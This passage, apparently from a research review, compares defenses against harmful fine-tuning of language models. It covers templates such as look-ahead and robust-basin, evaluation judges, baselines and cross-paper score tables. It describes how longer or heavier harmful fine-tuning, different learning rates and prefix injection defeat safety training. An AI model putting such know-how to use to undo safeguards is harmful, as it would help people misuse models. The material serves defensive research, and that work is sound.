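| Look-ahead | $L_a(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | One who trains much as in the simulation | Those who train for longer, or with other data or settings |
| Coupling | $L_a(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | One who trains on harmful data and ignores general ability | Those who also train to preserve general ability |

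Vaccine and Targeted Vaccine have the robust-basin form. So do VAA, which concentrates on the safety examples that a trial attack makes the model forget, and SAM-unlearning, which removes knowledge in a way that should survive small weight changes. AntiDote trains against small weight changes that a second network generates. LoX strengthens the main directions in which safety training changed the weights. It involves no training, but Zloczower and colleagues count it as an analogue of this template.

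RepNoise is the only defense that uses information removal alone. Booster, Antibody, CTRAP and TAR use look-ahead, as does MLAC, an earlier method that also simulates several steps. KT-IPA combines information removal with look-ahead, and SEAM and SDD use coupling.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates have the same weakness. Each protects against a limited attacker, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits after the model is released.

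### One simulated step and many real ones

An invented example shows how this can happen with Booster. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and its harmful loss for $w$ between 0 and 10 is

$$L_h(w) = 4 - 3\left(\frac{w}{10}\right)^4$$

The developer releases the model at $w = 1$ and simulates a step of length $s = 1$. The loss falls as $w$ grows, so harmful training increases $w$.

| Harmful steps of length 1 | $w$ | Harmful loss |
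|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.9997 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.9952 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.9232 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.6112 |
| 7 | 8 | 2.7712 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.0000 |

The simulated step lowers the loss by only 0.0045, so Booster's penalty is close to zero and gives the developer almost no reason to change the model. After nine steps, however, the loss has fallen by about 3, which means the typical chance of each token in a harmful answer has risen from about 2% to 37%.

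A second invented model has a harmful loss that starts at 4 and falls by 0.1 per step. Booster's penalty is 22 times as large for this model as for the first, although its loss is still 3.1 after nine steps. The penalty therefore favors the first model, which is much worse for the defender in the long run.

The example assumes that every step has the same length. Under plain gradient descent, steps are short where the slope is small, and an attacker with a learning rate of 1 would need a little over 400 steps to reach $w = 10$. A small slope can therefore delay the attack. But the Booster experiments, like many in this literature, fine-tune with AdamW, which rescales its steps, so a small gradient does not necessarily produce a small step.

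A real model has billions of weights, and training against one step may also help against later ones. In Huang and colleagues' default 2,000-step test, the harmful score was 8.3% with Booster and 33.7% without a defense. But when they increased the user's dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples, and so the attack from 1,000 to 5,000 steps, the harmful score rose from 3.8% to 50.9% with Booster and from 13.6% to 75.3% without a defense. The larger datasets also contained more distinct harmful examples, so this test does not isolate the effect of longer training. Zloczower and colleagues later kept the dataset fixed and trained for longer, and harmfulness ended above its starting level in all 72 runs on defended models.

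### What this means for comparing defenses

A test that resembles a defense's own simulated attack favors that defense. TAR gives the clearest evidence, because Tamirisa and colleagues added an attack to the simulation after that attack had broken an earlier version. Without it in training, 500-step attacks of the same type restored the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions to an average of 58.7%. With a 64-step version in training, they restored accuracy to only 29.7%, where guessing would give 25%. The addition was a sensible improvement, and it also lowered the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. But TAR's result on a given attack therefore depends partly on whether its developers had anticipated a similar one. TAR held up less consistently against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates unlike those in the simulation.

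The amount of harmful training in the test can also determine which defense looks better. Yi and colleagues tested Booster and CTRAP on datasets with 5% to 25% harmful data and on entirely harmful datasets of 100 to 500 examples. The table shows average harmful scores in percent.

| Model and test data | No defense | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mixed | 22.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, wholly harmful | 34.2 | 25.2 | 10.4 |
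| Qwen2-7B, mixed | 15.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, wholly harmful | 22.4 | 26.8 | 1.5 |

The two defenses look about equally good on the mixed data, but on wholly harmful data, Booster gives little protection to Llama-2-7B and leaves Qwen2-7B worse off than with no defense. This fits the idea that a penalty on one small step weakens under heavier training. But CTRAP also simulates a single step, so the length of the simulation cannot be the whole explanation.

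Part of the difference may come from how a judge scores a collapsed model. When an attacked CTRAP model answers a harmful question with "error error error", the judge marks the answer as harmless. On the harmful score alone, the collapsed model looks as safe as one that refuses, although it is useless. That outcome is a success for an open-weight developer, but a service could end up returning a broken model to a customer who accidentally uploaded some harmful data. Yi and colleagues measured fine-tuning accuracy only after training on entirely benign data, where CTRAP did about as well as no defense, so their results do not show what such a customer would get.

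The opposite error is also possible, because an attacked model can lose general ability and still write answers that a judge flags. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues on a CTRAP-defended version of the open model Zephyr-7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on general-knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a loss of about 13% of the original score. The defense failed if judged by harmfulness alone, but it would have succeeded if the 10% limit on lost ability that Hossain and colleagues use were applied to this accuracy measure. A model that has lost an eighth of its score might still be quite useful to a criminal, so the verdict depends heavily on where researchers set the limit.

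### Where the classification simplifies

The two strategies are harder to separate than they appear from the count of twelve and three. Zloczower and colleagues classify TAR as anchoring, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR keeps hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general accuracy is low too. They see this as the attacker's problem, though they warn that harmless users would have to keep hazardous text out of their own data. SEAM combines self-destruction with resistance, since it also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that a method can pursue both aims, and they classify each method by its main one.

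The templates do not always match the published objectives. Zloczower and colleagues write that every defense they surveyed includes a capability term, because a model trained without one would be useless. But the published objectives of Vaccine and Booster have no such term, and the ordinary part of their safety training uses only harmful prompts paired with refusals. Zloczower and colleagues also classify AntiDote inconsistently, as a robust-basin defense in their tables and a look-ahead defense in their text.

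Yi and colleagues group alignment-stage defenses differently, into those that train against simulated disturbances, such as Vaccine, Booster and TAR, and those that try to remove harmful knowledge, such as RepNoise. Li and colleagues also treat removal as a separate category, reasoning that it concerns whether an attacker can recover the harmful information at all.

Defenses with the same template can also assume attackers of very different strength. Booster and TAR both look ahead, but Booster simulates one step on one kind of data, while TAR simulates up to 64 steps and several kinds of attack. The table classifies Antibody by its alignment stage alone, because the classification concerns open-weight models. The full method also reduces the influence of harmful examples during the customer's fine-tuning, which only a fine-tuning service can do.

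## Datasets, models, scores and baselines in the published papers

Defenses tend to do better on tests that resemble their own training, as TAR did, so any comparison depends on which tests the papers use. A table in the survey by Huang and colleagues lists the dataset, fine-tuning method and starting model for each of 38 defenses. One large group of these defenses was tested in similar ways, but there is little agreement among the rest.

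### Data and starting models of 38 defenses

Sixteen of the 38 rows list BeaverTails, a public collection of questions with safe and harmful answers, and 14 of these list nothing else. The table includes more than a dozen other sources of harmful text, but none appears in more than three rows. HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts from Qi and colleagues, appears in three, and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that pairs better and worse answers, appears in two.

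Papers that share an entry in the harmful-data column do not always use the same attack. In at least six rows, the column lists ordinary datasets such as Alpaca or GSM8K instead of harmful data. HEx-PHI contains only prompts, so researchers can test a model with it but need answers from elsewhere to train on it.

The starting models divide the papers more evenly. Twenty defenses start from a model that already has its developer's safety training, 17 start from a model without it, and one row leaves the entry blank. The choice of model goes together with the choice of data:

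| Starting model | BeaverTails | Other data or none listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already safety-trained | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not safety-trained | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Not stated | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Papers that use different harmful data often also use different kinds of starting model, so a reader cannot tell whether the data or the model explains a gap in their scores.

The papers agree more on the method of fine-tuning. Twenty-two defenses are tested only against LoRA, seven only against training of all the weights, and eight against both, while the method is unspecified in one row. Only two of the 38 rows involve RLHF. Huang and colleagues recommend roughly the reverse. They prefer experiments with RLHF, then training of all the weights, and LoRA last, but they acknowledge that LoRA needs far less memory and time.

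The count probably overstates how common BeaverTails is. Huang collected the papers alone, mainly by looking for work that cited an initial set of papers, which included two of Huang's own defenses, Vaccine and Lisa. This method favors papers that build on Huang's work and are likely to copy its tests. The survey acknowledges that the choice of initial papers may have introduced bias.

### Why the starting model matters

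Researchers can start from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has Meta's safety training, or start from the plain Llama-2-7B and do the safety training themselves. Huang and colleagues consider the chat model simpler for defenses that act during or after fine-tuning. But outsiders don't know everything Meta did in the safety training, so a defense might work only because of some unknown step in it. Huang and colleagues recommend the plain model for alignment-stage defenses, because these are meant to be part of the safety training. Most papers fit this advice. Eight of the 11 alignment-stage defenses in the table start from a plain model, and 12 of the 17 fine-tuning-stage defenses start from a safety-trained one.

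Researchers' own safety training is much lighter than a developer's. The survey's experiments use 1,000 examples, each shown to the model 50 times, whereas Meta used about 100,000 safety examples for its Llama 2 chat model. Huang and colleagues found that their version made Llama-2-7B only slightly more resistant to harmful data than the same model with no safety training. This does not prove that models safety-trained by researchers are easier to attack, because developers' chat models also failed quickly in the attacks of 2023. But a defense may help one kind of model more than the other.

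Whether a defense works can depend on the size of its safety dataset. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Booster with safety datasets of different sizes. Booster's harmful score after an attack was 8.3% with 1,000 safety examples and 62.2% with 100.

Oddly, Hu and colleagues' undefended model classified 81.5% of movie reviews correctly after fine-tuning on wholly benign SST2 data, but 91.7% when 5% of the data was harmful. They suggest that safety training had made the model less able to learn, and that the harmful examples partly reversed this effect. If they are right, fine-tuning accuracy in such a test partly measures how well a model recovers from the researchers' own safety training. A chat model from a large developer might not have this problem.

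### Four ways to score a model

The papers also measure harmfulness in different ways. Vaccine, Lisa, Booster, Antidote and RepNoise use a moderation model to judge answers. Safe LoRA, PTST and the attack experiments of Qi and colleagues have GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The vision-language defense VLGuard uses string matching, which usually means searching the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot". TAR's tests of hazardous knowledge use only multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark.

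Suppose someone asks a fine-tuned model how to get into a neighbor's house unnoticed, and it replies: "I can't help with burglary. People who do this usually look for an unlocked back door while the owners are at work." The methods could plausibly score this invented answer as follows.

| Method | What it looks at | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | Whether the answer contains a phrase of refusal | Safe |
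| Moderation model | Whether the text falls into a harmful category | Harmful |
| GPT-4 rating | How harmful the answer is, from 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Whether the model knows certain hazardous facts | No result |

If a model gave 100 answers like this one, its harmful score would be 0% by string matching and 100% by the moderation model. Its average GPT-4 rating would be 3, the middle of the scale, but the harmfulness rate that Qi and colleagues report would be 0%, because it counts only answers rated 5.

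Multiple-choice accuracy measures a model's knowledge rather than its compliance. A model can know a lot about dangerous biology and refuse to discuss it, or comply with every request and know very little. The scale also starts at the accuracy of random guessing rather than at zero.

Huang and colleagues found that papers use "harmfulness score", "attack success rate" and "harmfulness classifier scores" for the same general property, and they urge researchers to settle on "harmful score" and "fine-tune accuracy". Common names would help readers, but they would not make a percentage of flagged answers comparable with an average rating.

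Cost and common practice influence the choice of judge. According to Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 reflects human judgment accurately, and reviewers are less likely to question it because most safety research uses it. But many research groups cannot afford it, whereas an open moderation model is free. Other researchers have less confidence in general-purpose language models as judges, and there is also evidence that a purpose-built moderation model can fail badly.

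### Judges and incoherent answers

All the scores for written answers work best when the answer makes sense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, examined what happens when it does not. They fine-tuned four chat models, with one to eight billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They tried four LoRA settings for each pair of model and dataset, and tested the model after each of five epochs. Each test used 1,840 safety questions, and Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. They also measured the perplexity of the answers, which is high when another language model (here GPT-2) gives the text a low probability. High perplexity is a rough sign of incoherence.

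Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, train a model to answer with a single letter or word. Some models trained on them began to answer harmful questions this way too, so a request for dangerous instructions might get only the letter "C". Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe, though they gave no useful help with causing harm. For Qwen-3-4B, which the paper examines most closely on this point, harmfulness rates generally rose with perplexity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard misclassified a lack of ability as a lack of safety, probably because these exchanges were unlike its training data.

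This kind of error could change the verdict on a defense. Qwen-3-4B had a harmfulness rate of 27.0% before fine-tuning. The rate was 48.7% for the version that learned ARC best with ordinary LoRA and 5.8% for the best version with Safe LoRA. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that Safe LoRA reduced the loss of coherence on ARC and BoolQ, so some of the difference may come from answers that the judge could read properly.

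The collapsed CTRAP models show the opposite problem, because their judge marks incoherent answers as harmless. Incoherence can therefore raise or lower the harmful score, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming it always has the same effect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score. They also suggest rewriting the harmful prompts in the format of the user's task, for example as multiple-choice questions, so that a model trained to answer in single letters can give a meaningful answer.

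Their main proposal is to choose the training settings as a practitioner would, by accuracy on the task, and to measure safety afterwards. Harmfulness generally rose in the first and second epochs and then fell, while accuracy was usually highest at the end of training. Testing after only one epoch could therefore show more damage than a practitioner who trains for longer would see.

The results for Safe LoRA under this rule are mixed. In 11 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the most accurate Safe LoRA model was less harmful than the most accurate ordinary LoRA model, though in one of these the gap was only 0.02 percentage points. On a dataset of science questions, Safe LoRA reduced the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-1B from 10.8% to 8.3%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4%. On the same data, it raised the harmfulness of Qwen-3-8B from 5.7% to 9.7%. A paper that tested only one of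 these models could therefore find that Safe LoRA reduces harmfulness or that it increases it, depending on the model.

The safety results also depended on the judge and the test questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge, which decides whether an answer complies with the request, to score the models trained on Alpaca. Between the first and the fifth epoch, Llama-3.2-1B became less harmful by Llama Guard's scores but more compliant by the second judge's. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

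These experiments used only harmless training data, so they do not show how often judges misclassify outputs from a model deliberately trained on harmful answers. Incoherent outputs may be rarer from such a model because the attacker trains it to write full answers.

### The shared BeaverTails protocol

Of the 12 defenses that combine BeaverTails with a plain starting model, all but SOMF have Huang or Li Shen as an author. Huang is an author of nine: Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, Pharmacist, Lisa, Surgery, Antidote and Panacea. Li Shen is an author of five of those nine, as well as VAA and BDS.

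BDS (Bayesian Data Scheduler), Hu and colleagues' defense, shows how the protocol spreads. They write that their setup mainly follows those of Booster and Vaccine to make the comparison fair. Their test has much the same steps as the standard Antibody test. It uses the same starting model, source of harmful data, learning rate and number of epochs, and it reports the same two scores. The default harmful-data ratio is lower, at $p = 0.1$, and the benign data comes from a task such as SST2, the news-classification dataset AGNews, or GSM8K. The protocol has also spread beyond Huang's collaborators, since Antibody uses it and none of its authors worked on any of the nine defenses.

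This consistency lets readers compare two papers in the cluster without allowing for a different judge or learning rate. It also lets researchers check or reuse earlier results. On SST2, Hu and colleagues report harmful scores of 8.3% for Booster and 33.7% for no defense, the same figures as in the Booster paper. They either reproduced the earlier results to the decimal or reused them, in which case the agreement is not independent confirmation.

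The protocol also fixes some choices that favor certain defenses, such as the low ratio of harmful data. Hu and colleagues say earlier evaluations stopped at low ratios because existing methods struggle at higher ones. In their own tests, Booster's harmful score rose from 8.3% at $p = 0.1$ to 77.2% at $p = 0.5$, while BDS's stayed below 2% even when all the data was harmful. A low ratio is still reasonable for a service that screens uploads, but much less so for open weights.

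Results also depend on the user task. Booster's harmful score was between 6% and 9% on SST2, AGNews and GSM8K. But when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on AlpacaEval, which consists of general questions with free-form answers, Booster scored 36.7% and the undefended model 40.7%. Based on the three standard tasks alone, one would have expected Booster to work on AlpacaEval too. Many customers of a fine-tuning service probably have tasks closer to AlpacaEval than to SST2, which involves classifying movie reviews.

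SST2 and AGNews call for very short answers, like the two datasets that made models incoherent in the experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Models could also become incoherent in the BeaverTails protocol, and neither of its two scores would show it. A model that answered a harmful question with "positive" would probably count as safe, even though it had not refused.

In these tests, BeaverTails supplies the refusals for the safety training, the harmful answers for the attack and the test prompts, and the same project produced the judge. This overlap may not always make the test easier. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hsiung and colleagues in which safeguards were more fragile when the safety data resembled the later fine-tuning data.

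### How papers choose their baselines

Even closely related defenses may lack a fair comparison. SaLoRA and Safe LoRA both change LoRA to preserve safety, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the two papers differ in which layers they train, the size of the LoRA matrices, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge. Readers therefore can't compare the two defenses from the published scores alone, and a direct comparison requires one paper to run the other's method as a baseline.

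Papers in the BeaverTails cluster mostly choose baselines from within it. Hu and colleagues list five "representative defense baselines": Booster, Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning is the undefended reference model, so only four are defenses, and three of those are Huang's. Hu and colleagues' choices are sensible in one respect, because they fit the protocol and include Booster, which they regard as the best earlier method.

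BDS trains the model on safety data and the customer's data together and gives each of the customer's examples a weight. If an example fits the model worse than the weighted average of the others, its weight goes down. Because the model is learning to refuse at the same time, harmful examples tend to fit badly and lose influence. The closest alternatives are therefore defenses that filter or select the customer's data. Hu and colleagues criticize such methods for relying on heuristic rules or hand-tuned thresholds, but their main comparison does not include one. Three of the four defenses it does include act before the customer's data arrives, so they cannot adapt to it. The comparison shows that BDS does better than Booster in the standard test, but not whether it does better than a good filter.

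Research on open weights uses a different set of baselines. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense called SpecDef. The top singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it can stretch its input. SpecDef greatly enlarges these values in a few matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. Further training at ordinary learning rates then makes the model break down.

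For harmful fine-tuning, Rosati and colleagues compare SpecDef only with RepNoise and TAR, which they call the strongest known methods for that problem. For relearning attacks, in which an attacker restores hazardous knowledge that a developer has removed, they test ten earlier defenses because they consider this the best-developed area of research on resistance to training. All ten failed when they varied the learning rate. Seven of the ten do not appear among the 38 defenses in the survey by Huang and colleagues, which suggests that research on the two problems overlaps little.

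RepNoise and TAR are natural choices for open weights, since both were designed for that setting. But the description of RepNoise as one of the strongest methods is hard to reconcile with the results of Hu and colleagues. Averaged over five harmful-data ratios from 0 to 0.2, RepNoise had a harmful score of 31.0%, hardly better than the 33.6% for no defense, while Booster had 10.9%. These results show that a defense's reputation in one setting is a poor reason to include or exclude it in the other. They don't show that Booster would be the stronger baseline against an attacker with the weights, because the test assumes a fine-tuning service.

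The two papers also define success differently. Rosati and colleagues count the training steps until the attacked model scores above 60% or breaks down, meaning its perplexity doubles. They treat a breakdown as a success for the defender, so the same step count can reflect either a successful attack or a successful defense. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B and the SpecDef version both have a count of 10 in the relearning test. By then, the undefended model had reached 60.9% accuracy on hazardous biology, while the SpecDef model had broken down and scored 19.5%, which is below chance.

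RepNoise is the only defense in the main comparisons of both papers, but its results cannot be used to compare the other defenses across the two papers. Hu and colleagues measure how harmful a model is after a fixed amount of training, while Rosati and colleagues measure how much training it takes to reach a fixed score.

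## How the same defense scores in different papers

Researchers who propose a new defense often use Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise and Lisa as baselines, so readers can compare each one's results across papers. The papers that introduced Booster and RepNoise reported large improvements, and the Vaccine paper reported a smaller one. Later papers often report much weaker results for these defenses, and in some of their tests the defended model was less safe than the undefended one.

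Most of these later results come from five papers, each of which proposes its own defense for fine-tuning services:

- Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, train a model to judge whether a question, or its own half-finished answer, is harmful.
- Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, use a safety-trained "teacher" model to filter the customer's data and guide the training.
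- Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, remove the part of each training step that works against safety.
- Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, keep the model's final internal state on a few harmful questions close to what it was before fine-tuning.
- Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of safety examples on which the model may get noticeably worse.

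### Comparing each defense with its own undefended model

Comparing raw harmful scores across papers can be misleading. With GSM8K as the user's task, models defended with Vaccine had a harmful score of 23.6% in the standard test of Nguyen and colleagues and an average of 23.1% in a test by Ham and colleagues. But the undefended models scored 23.9% and 44.3%, so Vaccine barely reduced the harmful score in the first test and nearly halved it in the second.

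Undefended scores differ this much even between tests that look alike. Four of the papers fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K, and used the BeaverTails moderation model as the judge. The undefended model scored 16.2% in Ham and colleagues, 32.3% in Jiang and Pan, 51.0% in Entesari and Fazlyab, and 71.1% in Lu and colleagues. Both the models and their safety training differed. Ham and colleagues found that increasing the safety data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples lowered the undefended score on Llama3-8B from 48.1% to 16.2%. A defense tested after that much safety training would get a low score even if it had no effect.

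The table therefore gives the undefended score next to the defended ones. All figures are harmful scores in percent, and a range of $p$ means the score is averaged over several ratios. The *Booster* row gives only that paper's result for its own defense.

| Paper | Model | User's task | $p$ | Judge | No defense | Vaccine | Booster | RepNoise | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Booster* | Llama-2-7B | SST2 | 0.1 | BeaverTails | 33.7 | – | 8.3 | – | – |
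| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.2 | BeaverTails | 23.9 | 23.6 | 9.1 | – | 5.9 |
| Jiang and Pan | Llama-2-7B | Average of three | 0.1 | BeaverTails | 38.8 | 25.7 | 3.5 | 36.3 | – |
| Jiang and Pan | Llama-2-7B | AGNews, prefix injection | 0.1 | BeaverTails | 79.7 | 75.4 | 66.2 | 74.4 | – |
| Jiang and Pan | Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | Average of three | 0.1 | BeaverTails | 19.5 | 14.1 | 42.2 | 21.6 | – |
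| Ham and colleagues | Llama3-8B | GSM8K, average of four dataset sizes | 0.1 | BeaverTails | 44.3 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 51.1 | 8.1 |
| Ham and colleagues | Gemma2-9B | GSM8K | 0.1 | BeaverTails | 26.1 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 7.6 |
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-IT | SST2 | 0.05–0.25 | Llama Guard 3 | 49.4 | – | – | – | 32.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | SST2 | 0.05–0.3 | BeaverTails | 69.0 | 62.8 | 61.1 | – | 34.8 |
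| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of four | 0.1 | BeaverTails | 70.7 | 62.5 | 62.3 | – | 52.5 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B | SST2 | 0.1 | BeaverTails | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 | – | 42.1 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B | SST2 | 0.5 | BeaverTails | 54.6 | 68.8 | 66.5 | – | 48.9 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-9B | SST2 | 0.5 | BeaverTails | 67.0 | 60.1 | 62.8 | – | 61.2 |
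| Entesari and Fazlyab | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SST2 | 0.5 | BeaverTails | 91.0 | 85.1 | 89.4 | – | 88.7 |

Scores within a row are comparable, but a difference between two rows could have many causes because the experiments were set up differently.

Two of the rows need a caveat. In the prefix-injection test, the harmful questions carry extra wording meant to get past refusals, and the safety training did not include this wording. All the defenses look weak on this test, but it measures more than the effect of harmful fine-tuning. The undefended model scored 70.3% after training on entirely benign data, so the harmful examples added only about nine points.

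The other is the Vaccine result for Qwen2.5-7B, which probably contains a copying error. At three of the four ratios, Lu and colleagues report exactly the same Vaccine scores for this model as for Llama-3.1-8B. The average they print for Qwen, 62.8%, fits the Llama scores, but the Qwen scores average 61.8%. A third model, Gemma-1.1-7B, also shows a small effect (61.6% with Vaccine and 67.6% without), so the error probably does not change the conclusion.

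### How each defense did

Lisa has the most consistent results, in that it was safer than the undefended model in every comparison in the four later papers that include it. The size of the benefit varied widely, however. Lisa cut the harmful score from 44.3% to 8.1% in one test by Ham and colleagues, but only from 91.0% to 88.7% in one by Entesari and Fazlyab. It was also less effective when there was more harmful data. In tests by Yi and colleagues, Lisa scored 13.1% at $p = 0.05$, compared with 34.9% for the undefended model, and 44.5% at $p = 0.25$, compared with 53.8%. Lisa may be more consistent because it keeps returning to safety examples during the customer's training, whereas the other three defenses are applied before that training starts.

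In three papers, Booster cut Llama-2-7B's harmful score on ordinary harmful prompts by 62% to 91%. Results on other models were mixed. On Llama3-8B, Ham and colleagues found that Booster reduced the score from 16.2% to 5.9% at $p = 0.1$ but raised it from 57.3% to 65.1% at $p = 0.3$. On Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, the model defended with Booster was more than twice as harmful as the undefended one.

RepNoise fell furthest from its original result. Hu and colleagues had already found it hardly better than no defense, and Ham and colleagues found it worse than no defense on Llama3-8B with all four user tasks they tried. The RepNoise paper claims protection only against attack data similar to the defender's own. That limit does not explain Ham and colleagues' result, because they took all their harmful prompts from one dataset, BeaverTails.

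Vaccine usually helped a little, but it sometimes greatly reduced fine-tuning accuracy. In Ham and colleagues' GSM8K test at $p = 0.1$, it lowered the harmful score from 16.2% to 5.4% and fine-tuning accuracy from 39.9% to 23.2%. A customer who wanted a model for mathematics would probably not accept that loss of accuracy.

### Worse than no defense on Qwen-3.5-4B

Entesari and Fazlyab tested Vaccine and Booster on Qwen-3.5-4B with three user tasks and four harmful-data ratios from 0.05 to 0.5. Both defenses did worse than no defense in all 12 combinations. Some of the gaps are small. For Booster on SST2 at $p = 0.05$, the scores were 46.4% and 42.5%, and the undefended score varied by about four points between runs. But chance is unlikely to explain why every gap is in the same direction. On GSM8K the defended models were also less accurate, so better task performance did not offset the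 loss of safety.

Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that defenses of this kind shift harm around instead of controlling it when much of the data is harmful. This explanation fits the results for Booster, whose disadvantage on SST2 grew from 4 points at $p = 0.05$ to 12 points at $p = 0.5$. It doesn't fit those for Vaccine, which was about 15 points worse than no defense at the lowest ratio and 14 points worse at the highest. If the harmful data were the cause, the gap should have grown with the ratio. Perhaps the Vaccine model was already less safe before the attack, or became less safe by training on the benign data.

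The length of safety training also differed. Vaccine and Booster got 20 epochs, as in their original papers, while the undefended model got three. Entesari and Fazlyab, who also tested Antibody, write that its safety before the attack cannot be attributed to either its training objective or its number of epochs, because it changes both. The same objection applies to Vaccine and Booster. Long safety training did not necessarily do harm, since the Antibody model scored 20.4% before the attack and the undefended model 35.0%. An undefended model with 20 epochs of safety training would have made the comparison much clearer.

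The quality of the safety training is also in doubt. The developers had already safety-trained the three models, and Entesari and Fazlyab trained them further on 5,000 BeaverTails answers labeled as safe, which need not be refusals. Before any attack, this further training lowered the harmful score of Qwen-3.5-4B from 43.0% to 35.0%, but raised that of Qwen-3.5-9B from 43.4% to 54.6% and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 55.3% to 78.6%. A defense meant to preserve safety training can do little if that training makes the model more harmful.

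### Which explanations can be separated

**Learning rate and length of the attack.** Learning rate and attack length explain less of the difference in scores than one might expect, because most of the papers copied them from the same protocol. Nguyen and colleagues, Jiang and Pan, Yi and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Entesari and Fazlyab all fine-tune at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The number of training steps varies more, from about 625 for Lu and colleagues, who use larger batches, to 1,000 for Yi and colleagues and 2,000 for Jiang and Pan and for Entesari and Fazlyab.

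The last two papers are useful to compare because, on SST2 at $p = 0.1$, they use the same learning rate, number of steps, batch size, LoRA size, source of harmful data and judge. Their undefended scores are also almost equal.

| SST2, $p = 0.1$ | No defense | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Pan, Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 37.5 | 3.3 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab, Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 |

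The learning rate and the length of the attack alone cannot explain this difference, though the same learning rate could affect two models differently. The other possible explanations are the model, the data and length of the safety training, and how well each defense's settings suited the model.

**The model.** Comparisons within a single paper show that the model matters. When Ham and colleagues kept the task and ratio fixed, Booster cut the harmful score from 19.5% to 5.9% on Llama3-8B, barely changed it on Qwen2-7B (11.3% to 10.9%) and raised it on Gemma2-9B (26.1% to 29.0%). (Their undefended score for Llama3-8B is 19.5% here and 16.2% elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same test, but Booster is far below both.)

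But the choice of model can't fully explain the different results. In the CTRAP paper, Booster worked well for Qwen2-7B on mixed data, while Ham and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on the same model. One of Booster's creators co-wrote the CTRAP paper, which may have made it easier to find suitable settings.

Model family is also too coarse an explanation. At $p = 0.5$ on SST2, Vaccine and Booster were worse than no defense on Qwen-3.5-4B but better than no defense on Qwen-3.5-9B, mainly because the undefended 9B model did worse than the undefended 4B model. From the smaller model to the larger, the undefended score rose by 12.4 points (lower is better), while Vaccine's score fell by 8.7 and Booster's by 3.7. Comparing a defense with the undefended model in the same paper is much safer than comparing raw scores, but it depends on the undefended model having had reasonable safety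 training.

Jiang and Pan gave Llama-2-7B 20 epochs of safety training but Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct only five. Their experiments therefore don't show whether Booster's poor result on the Qwen model came from the model or from the shorter training.

**Settings copied from the original paper.** Lu and colleagues used the official settings for Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, and Entesari and Fazlyab copied theirs from the original papers wherever they could. Settings that work on Llama-2-7B may not work on a newer model. A poor setting can make a defense much worse than no defense, as happened in the Booster paper's own tests when the simulated step was too long.

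When researchers test a defense on a new model but keep its old settings, a bad result could mean that the defense does not suit the model, or only that the settings do not. Searching for better settings on the new model would help distinguish the two, and Booster did improve when researchers ran such a search for a shared benchmark.

### Baselines that get less tuning

Researchers usually tune their own defense more carefully than the baselines they compare it with. Lu and colleagues tried six strengths for their safety penalty, from 0 to 200, on the SST2 test that also appears in their main results. They report that strengths of 5 or less gave too little protection, while the strength they chose, 50, brought the harmful score down to 5.8%. The defense would have looked much weaker if another group had used it as a baseline with a strength of 5.

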